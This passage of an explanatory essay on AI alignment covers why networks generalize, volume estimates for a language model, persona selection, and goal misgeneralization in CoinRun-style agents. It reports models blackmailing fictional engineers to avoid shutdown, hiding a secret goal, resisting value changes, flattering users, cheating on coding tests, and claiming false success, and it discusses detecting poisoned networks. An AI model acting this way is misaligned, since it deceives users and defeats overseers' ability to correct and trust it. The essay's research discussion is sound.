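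Architecture also appears to matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network and a linear model, which adds up weighted features of the image, on the same 50,000 pictures with the same method. Both had somewhat under 300,000 adjustable numbers and fitted the training pictures perfectly. The network classified 92% of new pictures correctly, and the linear model 49%.

### Testing the volume hypothesis

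Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that volume explains most of this, a claim known as the volume hypothesis. It holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that don't, so gradient descent is more likely to land on them. If that is right, random guessing would also find good solutions, given enough time.

Tests have given mixed results. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that badly overfitted solutions exist in a small network but have too little volume to be likely. Peleg and Hein tested guessing directly in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) by drawing random weights and keeping only networks that made no errors on the training data. These networks generalized worse than ones trained by gradient descent. But guessing is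 so slow that they could use at most 32 examples with two categories, which a function that answers at random fits once in about 4.3 billion tries. Yang and colleagues then used a method from physics to estimate volumes with more data, and found that in many cases typical solutions generalized at least as well as trained ones.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which let them ask how many of the possible networks have a given accuracy on the training images and on new ones. With 76,000 weights or more, there are too many networks to count one by one, so their algorithm takes a random walk, flipping a few weights at a time and steering away from combinations of accuracies it has already visited often. Once it visits every combination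 equally often, the amount of steering each one needed gives an estimate of how common it is.

They could then compare the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image with the accuracy gradient descent achieves. The table gives the results for their basic network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where guessing scores 10%.

| Training images | Digits, random networks that fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random networks that fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
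|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Across all the networks and both versions of gradient descent, its lead was 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and 5 to 14 with 600. In a few cases the lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. So the path gradient descent takes contributes a lot when data are scarce and less as they accumulate, though it helped at every size tested. It is unknown whether the lead would disappear with millions of examples, and these networks are far simpler than a language model.

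Theoretical results are also mixed. For matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a neural network, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

Even where volume decides the outcome, the solution with the largest region is not always the best one. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained some networks on 60 handwritten digits and others on 60,000. Both fit the 60 digits, but the first got about 67.5% of new digits right and the second 97.7%. Among weights that fit the 60 digits, the worse solutions had the larger volume, which would explain why training on 60 digits never finds the better ones. Adding data shrinks nearly every region, but the regions of the worse solutions shrink fastest,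 until one that used to be relatively small is the largest left. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern in four image tasks, though not always in two simpler ones. If their account is right, volume favours the easiest solution that fits the data, and developers get a better one by adding examples that rule the easy one out.

### The chance of guessing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose measured volume in Pythia 31M, a small but real language model with about 31 million weights. They asked how likely it is that weights drawn from the model's starting distribution would behave like the trained model. A network counted as a match if its predictions differed from the trained model's by at most 0.01 nats (a unit of information) on average. If the trained model gave each of two words a 50% chance, a network that gave them 57% and 43% would be at about this limit.

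They estimated the volume like this:

1. Start at the trained weights and pick a random direction.
2. Move in a straight line until the predictions differ by more than the limit, and record the distance $r$.
3. Repeat for many directions and combine the distances.

For ordinary volume, with $n$ weights, the formula is

$$V=\frac{S_n}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^n\right]$$

where $S_n$ is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. To turn this into a probability, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by how likely the starting distribution is to produce it.

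Because the formula raises $r$ to the power of 31 million, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about $10^{134,000}$ times as much. A random sample almost always misses the longest directions, so the estimate almost always comes out too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more heavily from directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, using information that the training algorithm had already stored. They found that the chance of matching Pythia is about

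$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}$$

They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 bits computers normally use to store a weight. So either the estimated probability is still much too low, or training moved many weights to values that the starting distribution hardly ever produces.

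An outcome can be extremely improbable without anyone having aimed for it. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards had a chance of about 1 in $10^{68}$. Similarly, training always ends in some tiny region, and another run would end in a different one. But repeated training runs reliably produce models that predict text well, whereas repeated shuffles don't reliably produce useful orders. The set of all models that predict text well has more volume than Pythia's region alone, but no one would expect to find any of them by guessing weights. Training finds one every time because the data guide each step.

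This doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, which is only about the relative sizes of regions that fit the data. Pythia's region is tiny compared with the space of all weights, but it could still be large compared with other regions that fit the same text equally well.

### The local learning coefficient

The size of such a region depends on how close a match we demand. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is at most $c$ above the trained network's. As $c$ approaches zero,

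$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues took from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. It measures how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

In a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, if the extra loss is $u^2+v^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi c$, so $\lambda=1$. If the extra loss is $u^2$, then $v$ has no effect, and with $v$ between −1 and 1 the region is a strip with area $4\sqrt c$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Making the tolerance $c$ 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold and the strip only tenfold. In general, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights if changing them in any direction raises the loss quadratically, and lower if some changes raise it more slowly or not at all. Researchers therefore use $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity, with lower values for networks whose weights need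 less precision.

The coefficient describes how fast a region's volume shrinks with the tolerance, but not how large that volume is. Suppose that at tolerance $c$ one region has volume $c$ and another has volume $0.001\sqrt c$. The second has the lower coefficient, but it is larger only when $c$ is below one in a million. At the tolerances that matter in practice, the coefficient might therefore misidentify the larger region, which is one reason Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume directly.

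For Pythia, the volume shrank at about the maximum rate, with an exponent near half the number of weights. At that rate, tightening the limit from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would lower the chance of a match by another 31 million orders of magnitude. Studies of the local learning coefficient find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose think the difference arises because their own method measures changes in the model's predictions instead of its loss, or because the starting distribution cuts off directions in which the weights could otherwise move indefinitely.

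### Functions that agree on the data

All of these experiments test networks on data like their training data. The poisoned networks count as bad because they misread house numbers from the same collection, and a match with Pythia means similar predictions on 20 passages of ordinary text. Pakman and colleagues make a related objection to treating volume as a basic explanation. They argue that whether a network generalizes well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

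An AI with the intended goal and an AI whose goal differs from it only outside training can both compute functions that fit the training data. More data of the same kind can't change the odds between them, as with a catastrophic function that passes every test. Only the architecture's bias and the path of training could then favour one over the other. A bias toward simple functions helps if the intended function is simpler, but one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that it might not be.

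Belrose and Pope do cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that a network's performance on its training data is an excellent predictor of its performance on test data, even when the test data look fairly different. This is reassuring about skills but weaker evidence about goals, because an AI could keep all its skills in a new situation and use them to pursue a different goal.

Volume might also help researchers distinguish networks that behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the ordinary way, along with a poisoned copy. The two were indistinguishable on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network's region was smaller, even when measured using only those images. The researchers hope such estimates will eventually help detect hidden behaviour in AI systems. The method picks out the poisoned network because training it to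 do badly on other images makes its function more complicated. If an unintended goal is simpler than the intended one, its region could be larger, and the same test would make the network with the unintended goal look safer.

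## Whether human data pulls goals toward human concepts

If networks with different goals can fit the same training data, something other than fit has to favour the goals people want. For language models, the main candidate is what they have already learned from human writing. If that learning leads to a high $w$, the probability that training produces a goal near human concepts, then the tiny share of acceptable goals in the rest of goal space hardly matters.

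### How the pull would work

In pretraining, a model has to predict text about people, which is hard without some grasp of what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of David's ambition and of his choice between helping Linda and helping himself. By predicting an enormous number of such passages, a model would learn concepts like honesty, betrayal and harm.

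As far as anyone can tell, the model has no stable aims at this stage, and it will continue a con artist's letter as readily as an honest person's. Post-training then rewards honest and helpful answers. Gradient descent could produce these answers by building a new mechanism or by linking the model's behaviour to the concept of honesty it already has. The second takes a much smaller change, since Carlsmith estimates that pointing to an existing concept requires only about 50 weights. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

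Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't aim people directly at genetic fitness, because nobody had a concept of genetic fitness until recently. It had to work through cruder drives, such as hunger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to this history, arguing that it will be hard to predict what a trained AI will want, just as it would have been hard to predict that people would love ice cream. But a language model, unlike early humans, has a concept of the relevant goal, such as helpfulness, before anyone starts training it to be helpful.

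*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay from the AI company Mechanize, describes a second difference. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. The essay argues that a child's upbringing is a better analogy for training. Someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

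These differences remove an obstacle, but they don't establish that training will build goals from the concepts a model already has, or that such goals would be good. Those concepts include "what the person checking this will approve of" as well as "what is true", and both may fit the rewards. A model could also easily combine existing concepts into something like "honest unless nobody can check". The mechanism therefore gives more reason to think $w$ is high than to think $a$, the chance that a goal near human concepts is acceptable, is high.

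### Pure imitation

The case for safety is strongest for a system trained only to imitate humans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that gained such control and accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes hard toward good imitations. This argument requires only that the imitation is good and doesn't mention the system's goals.

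Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments to the contrary, including one they trace to Yudkowsky in 2008. In that argument, very good prediction may require decisions about what to think about, and the part of the system that makes them has accurate prediction as its goal. Controlling the world would help with almost any goal, so this part would try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component would need beliefs about what its actions do. It could believe that its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction, or that they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. The first belief is simpler, and it fits everything the component has experienced, because engineers work hard to stop a computation from affecting anything outside before it finishes. The component therefore has no reason to look for ways to influence the world.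 One could object that a system that predicts people well must already understand Earth, including its own computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that a component choosing between actions must also represent the effects of actions it doesn't take, which a description of the actual Earth doesn't include.

This reply is fairly convincing, partly because Cohen and Hutter also note that predicting the next action is a short-term goal, which gives little reason to seize power. Its main limitation is that it covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter say that other types of AI do worry them, and developers also reward chatbots for answers that people prefer and for solutions that a computer can verify, whether or not any human would have written them. It also matters which humans a system imitates, and how well it imitates them in situations no human has ever been in, such as running as a million copies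 at once.

### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues propose a weaker claim that covers post-training. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict that a training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer the question as the example does.

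In its strictest form, this is ordinary updating on evidence. If $P(c)$ is the probability that the Assistant is character $c$ before training on answer $y$ to question $x$, then afterwards it is

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose only three characters are possible, and the answer is code with a security flaw the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the flawed code | Probability after |
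|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% |

One example of flawed code that the user didn't ask for makes the malicious character 48 times as likely, and that character will also behave badly on subjects other than code. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters might have written it with the same probability, and the example would not have changed how likely each character is. That would explain why training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiments unless the user in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting it. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong but find the general idea useful.

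They also report that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, can be trained on a pretrained model and still work on the post-trained one. This suggests that post-training mostly keeps existing concepts. They add that current tools may find reused concepts more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward reuse.

In another experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. So a description of a character was enough to change how the model played it.

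Human writing can also give a model bad goals. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. If a real system adopted this goal, it would have got it from human writing, and people would still not be able to live with it. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which would make it easier to recognise but not necessarily rare.

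The Assistant may also not be what determines the system's behaviour. Some people picture a language model as a shoggoth, an alien creature with inscrutable aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. In a milder possibility, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple routine that switches to whichever character is holding the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of the characters wanted it.

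Marks and colleagues find little sign of a shoggoth when they give post-trained models text that isn't formatted as a chat, because the models mostly continue it much as a pretrained model would. In one exception, a user writes that a coin flip will decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a question about dice, which it likes, or a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The text breaks off just before the result. The model wrote the result that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically split its probability about evenly between the two results. So the Assistant's preferences influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The setting is artificial, and Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence decides between these pictures.

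Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant to account for most of a model's goal-directed behaviour. First, post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and mostly draw out abilities it already had. Second, reusing the ability to simulate characters is a simple and effective way to fit the post-training data, because a helpful person could show the behaviour that developers reward in chats. They think the first reason may weaken as post-training grows, and they are less sure about the second. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters, since networks that learned chess and Go from scratch became superhuman without any human examples. Marks and colleagues have the impression that their account predicted behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as at the beginning, although developers had greatly increased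 post-training during the year.

### Whether different learners find the same concepts

$w$ could also be high without human writing, because some concepts may be useful to anything that has to predict the world. The concept "tree" summarises many facts compactly, so a mind with no connection to humans might well arrive at it too. Alignment researchers call this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Carlsmith makes a related point, that finding human-like concepts inside AI systems is less surprising if those concepts correspond to real divisions in nature.

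The hypothesis is more plausible for trees than for fairness, which matters mainly to creatures that live as people do. An AI would still need a concept of fairness to predict people, but it could have that concept without having fairness as a goal. Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* allows for this, since he expects capable AIs to arrive at roughly the same picture of the world while their goals can still differ.

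Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' preferences converge as well. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as an AI gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models over and over which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their means by their combined spread:

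$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. These models were also less likely to have circular preferences, where they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened in under 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Chatbots' stated preferences are therefore more than noise, though it's unclear how well they predict what a model would do with real power.

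Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suggest that this comes from pretraining on overlapping data. That would support the idea that human data shapes values, but not the natural abstraction hypothesis, since testing it would require comparing systems that learned from different data. AI companies also post-train their models for similar purposes, which could produce the same pattern.

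Mazeika and colleagues compared AI models' preferences on 150 US policy proposals with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, which they simulated with a language model. Most of the AI models clustered closely together, consistent with earlier reports that chatbots lean left. A model trained on many people's writing can apparently end up in a small part of the range of human opinion.

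Mazeika and colleagues also found stranger preferences. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives in different countries that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They add that, if asked outright, the model may deny preferring one country's population to another. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also less willing to have their values changed.

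These preferences concern human things, like lives and countries, but hardly anyone would endorse how the model weighs them. They resemble the goals Neth described, which include everything people care about but trade it off at the wrong rates. However, people wrote all the options in the experiment, so it can't detect an aim that has no name in human language, and it would make a model's values look somewhat human even if they weren't.

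### Changing what models read about AI

If a model takes its character from human writing, changing the writing should change the character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

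The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

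| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AIs had a far larger effect than stories about bad ones, and the effect carried over to questions that the documents didn't cover. Much of it survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on stories about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning what bad behaviour looks like may make that behaviour easier for post-training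 to target.

This is good evidence that descriptions of AI affect what a model says an AI would do. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because the test measures how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and a good predictor will change its prediction after reading a million stories about trustworthy AIs. The models were also small, and Tice and colleagues trained each kind only once. In a separate test, the stories about trustworthy AIs did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

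Developers have since tried similar training on larger models. They usually add the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. In one experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. So the documents a model is trained on can determine which of several values it learns from the same examples.

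Anthropic, too, has reported success with this kind of training. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, training on prompts very like the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour on a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and fictional stories about admirable AIs did improve alignment, although this material looked nothing like the tests. One would expect this if the documents and stories strengthened a character, while the prompts only taught the model how to respond in situations like the test.

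OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results. The effects of midtraining tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and the models showed no clear improvement on more realistic tests. But in Anthropic's work, the effects could survive later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it's hard to say why their results differed.

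### Knowing a rule and acting on it

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of whether models adopt the values they read about. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives each run to a qualified crew that has had few runs that year, or pick the cheapest crews. Some models read documents about clerks who followed the charter, and others read about clerks who minimised costs.

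Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost-cutting led to the same choice, so the examples couldn't teach the models which motive to have. They then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. Models with about 110 billion weights, each previously trained on 190 million tokens about one of the motives, usually acted on that motive. The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about cost-cutting chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time.

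However, this influence was easy to override. When 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, favoured cost-cutting over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation it was almost indistinguishable from the model trained without those examples. It still knew the charter, and still said it preferred following rules to making a profit. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew.

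Reading also only partly taught rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of those examples. Reading about the charter raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described clerks following the two clauses but included no worked examples.

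This is strong evidence that a model can describe a value accurately, endorse it when asked, and not act on it. But it doesn't show that training pulls models away from human concepts. Cutting costs is as human an aim as fairness, so the 164 examples moved the model from one human motive to another. The charter was also made up and introduced late in training, whereas honesty appears throughout the models' training data. The researchers mostly ran each version once, and the task was simple.

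### Predicting people is not becoming like them

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human-like behaviour in language models doesn't show that they have human-like goals, because learning to predict people doesn't make a system like them. A detective can become very good at anticipating burglars without wanting to burgle anyone. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting kind people and swindlers equally well, so the model needn't resemble either. Understanding a value also doesn't entail holding it. A superintelligence could know exactly what people want and not care, just as con artists understand trust extremely well without being trustworthy.

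In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence about what is inside it, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. They say that many different goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of those goals would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard.

Human writing is also full of cruelty, deception and fictional machines that turn on their makers, so even if a model absorbs human motives, it may absorb the wrong ones. The paperclip answer shows how easily a model can reproduce a story about a rogue AI, and Tice and colleagues' models made better choices when they were trained on less text about AI.

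Barnett and colleagues reply that the claim about friendly behaviour would apply to anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody should take the possibility of a plot seriously without specific evidence. They also object that the theory makes no falsifiable predictions, since its defenders say that each new observation was compatible with it all along.

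As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things too, and that one would expect stranger failures if AIs had alien drives.

The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust a coworker partly because she is human, and we know from long experience how people's motives relate to their behaviour. Whether an AI's motives relate to its behaviour in the same way is in dispute. The second argument is better but has a similar gap, because a system that has learned to imitate people will fail in human-looking ways whether or not its motives are human. A model's ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence for either side. Carlsmith makes a fair complaint that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour in new situations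 as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it's easy.

Experiments that change the training data are more informative because they show where behaviour comes from. Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona feature that controls misbehaviour in many fine-tuned models, and training on documents about admirable AIs changes how Claude behaves in situations the documents don't mention. Both results would be odd if a model's aims had nothing to do with the characters in its training text. But none of these experiments can rule out a system that adopts a character only when the stakes are low.

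A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay objected instead that the focus on alien motives is a distraction. The commenter argued that people also have conflicting preferences, and that a single human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster. If so, showing that an AI's drives are human would settle less than either side assumes. In the formula, the chance of an acceptable goal is only $a$ even when $w=1$.

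### How much the evidence raises w

Whether human data pulls a system's goals toward human concepts depends on how developers build the system. Human data has no such effect on a network that learns entirely by trial and error without it, as the chess and Go programs did. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, such a network might still learn some human concepts, but there is hardly any evidence that it would adopt them as goals.

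For a pretrained model that only continues text, $w$ is close to 1, because any aims in its output belong to characters from human writing. It's doubtful, though, that such a model has goals of its own.

For chat assistants pretrained on human text and then post-trained mainly on human preferences, the evidence supports a $w$ well above one half. These models appear to reuse concepts from pretraining, and both reading and fine-tuning shift them in ways that make sense as changes of character. If $a$ is 0.2, a confident pessimist needs a $w$ below 5%, which is now hard to defend for this kind of model. Pessimists have a better argument that $a$ might be low, since the same evidence includes paperclips, unequal lives and a charter that a model praised and ignored.

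The estimate is much less certain for agents trained largely on tasks a computer can check. They start from the same human concepts, but the rewards may favour whatever completes the task, and experiments disagree about how much of a character survives this training. For these agents, a $w$ of 0.3 and a $w$ of 0.9 are both defensible. They are also the systems most likely to get the chance to act on their goals.

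## When training settles on a proxy

An agent can have a goal made entirely of familiar human concepts and still be dangerous. In the formula, $a$ is the chance that a goal near human concepts is acceptable. The main thing that could lower $a$ is a proxy goal, which agrees with the intended goal in training but departs from it elsewhere. Proxy goals are hard to remove because the reward depends only on what the agent does, and agents with different goals can behave the same way throughout training.

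### Four goals and one reward

Suppose developers train an agent to fix software bugs. The agent edits a program, a computer runs tests, and a person reads the agent's account of its work. At least four goals would lead the agent to do well.

| What the agent wants | A bug it can fix | A bug it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| To give the user a working program | Fixes it | Admits that it failed |
| The rater's approval | Fixes it | Claims success if the rater will probably believe it |
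| A high score | Fixes it | Looks for a way to raise the score anyway |
| To finish the task by any means | Fixes it | Tries things the user hasn't allowed |

If training contains only bugs that the agent can fix, all four earn the same reward. They also all use concepts that appear throughout human writing, so learning from human text doesn't rule any of them out.

Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about chatbots in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the training data fit "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" as well as "do what's genuinely helpful", and that current AIs are learning the first. Their evidence is that chatbots flatter people, sometimes to the point of feeding a user's psychosis. This suggests that rewarding approval had an unwanted effect. But a chatbot could flatter people out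 of something like habit, without having approval as a goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves compare the flattery to an instinct.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of a proxy goal uses CoinRun, the video game in Krakovna and Kramar's example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

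An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so its score alone is a poor guide to its goal. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the small gap might come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent moved past the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents got much better at going for it in the test, and more variation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

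Other proxies were more persistent. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they instead trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a third game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent acted as if keys were valuable in themselves, routinely collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, though spare keys earned it nothing.

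Langosco and colleagues think a proxy can arise under just two conditions: training is varied enough to teach real skills, and something correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Almost every real problem meets both. Even then, the agent may not learn the proxy, because that depends on what is easier for the network to learn. They expect proxies to have an advantage because they can involve simpler features or give the agent more frequent feedback. An agent trying to go right can make progress at every step, whereas it reaches the coin only once.

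The agent's behaviour on the training levels can't show whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right. A single attempt on a level where the coin is somewhere else can be enough to tell. But an agent that goes right might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed more tests to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". The network may also have had more than one goal. The part that chose its moves learned to go right, while the part that predicted rewards learned a proxy based on location.

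These agents started from random weights and had no concept of a coin before training. They show that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but they are poor evidence about how often a language model would do so.

### What evolution selected for

Yudkowsky and Soares expect proxies to be the normal result of training a powerful AI, and their main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but the animals it produced mostly want other things. Squirrels hoard nuts, plausibly without knowing that this will give them food in winter. Storing nuts as part of a plan to survive and mate in spring would require concepts like "winter", and the ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter before they had brains that could form such concepts. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks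 that researchers have silenced.

The human taste for sweetness has a similar origin. Sweet foods were usually nutritious, and natural selection could link sugar to pleasure more easily than it could give people a built-in concept of nutrition. The link worked well until people learned to make unhealthy food that tastes better than anything their ancestors ate. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradient descent will likewise strengthen whatever produces useful behaviour most easily, and that the resulting drives will no longer serve the intended goal once an AI has more options.

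The squirrel example doesn't apply neatly to language models because, as Carlsmith pointed out, they have concepts like helpfulness before anyone starts rewarding them. But they also have the concept of a rater's approval by then.

Barnett and colleagues reply that gradient descent, unlike evolution, acts on the network directly. They liken evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, and they would expect that network's quirks to be hard to predict. Pope (2023) had made a related point about capabilities in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that a generation of animals loses everything it has learned when it dies.

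This is a good reason to doubt that AIs will be as unpredictable as evolved animals. But gradient descent acted directly on every weight of the agents trained to collect a coin, and they still learned to run past it. Precise control over the weights doesn't help when the training data fit two goals equally well, as they did here.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers, like breeders, choose what to select for and can change their methods when they dislike the results. If people bred an animal for friendliness, they would probably get friendly animals. Breeding describes what developers do better than natural selection does, and it gives more hope, but breeders can select only on what they observe. If dogs that steal food only when nobody is home look exactly like honest dogs, breeding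 from the dogs that seem well behaved won't remove the habit.

Another critique, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, disputes the premise that people don't care about what evolution selected for. It argues that fitness consists in spreading traits, so anyone who hopes to pass on some of their traits cares about fitness. That may be true of parents, but it doesn't explain away the taste for sweets, which leads people to eat things that harm their fitness by any definition.

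In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs greatly from evolution, since AIs learn from synthetic challenges and human text rather than from life in hunter-gatherer bands. These differences make them less hopeful, because they think people's capacity for love and friendship depended on the particular way humans evolved. That inference is strongest for an AI that learns without human text. A model that learns from human writing can pick up concern for others as part of a character, without repeating the evolutionary history that produced that concern in people.

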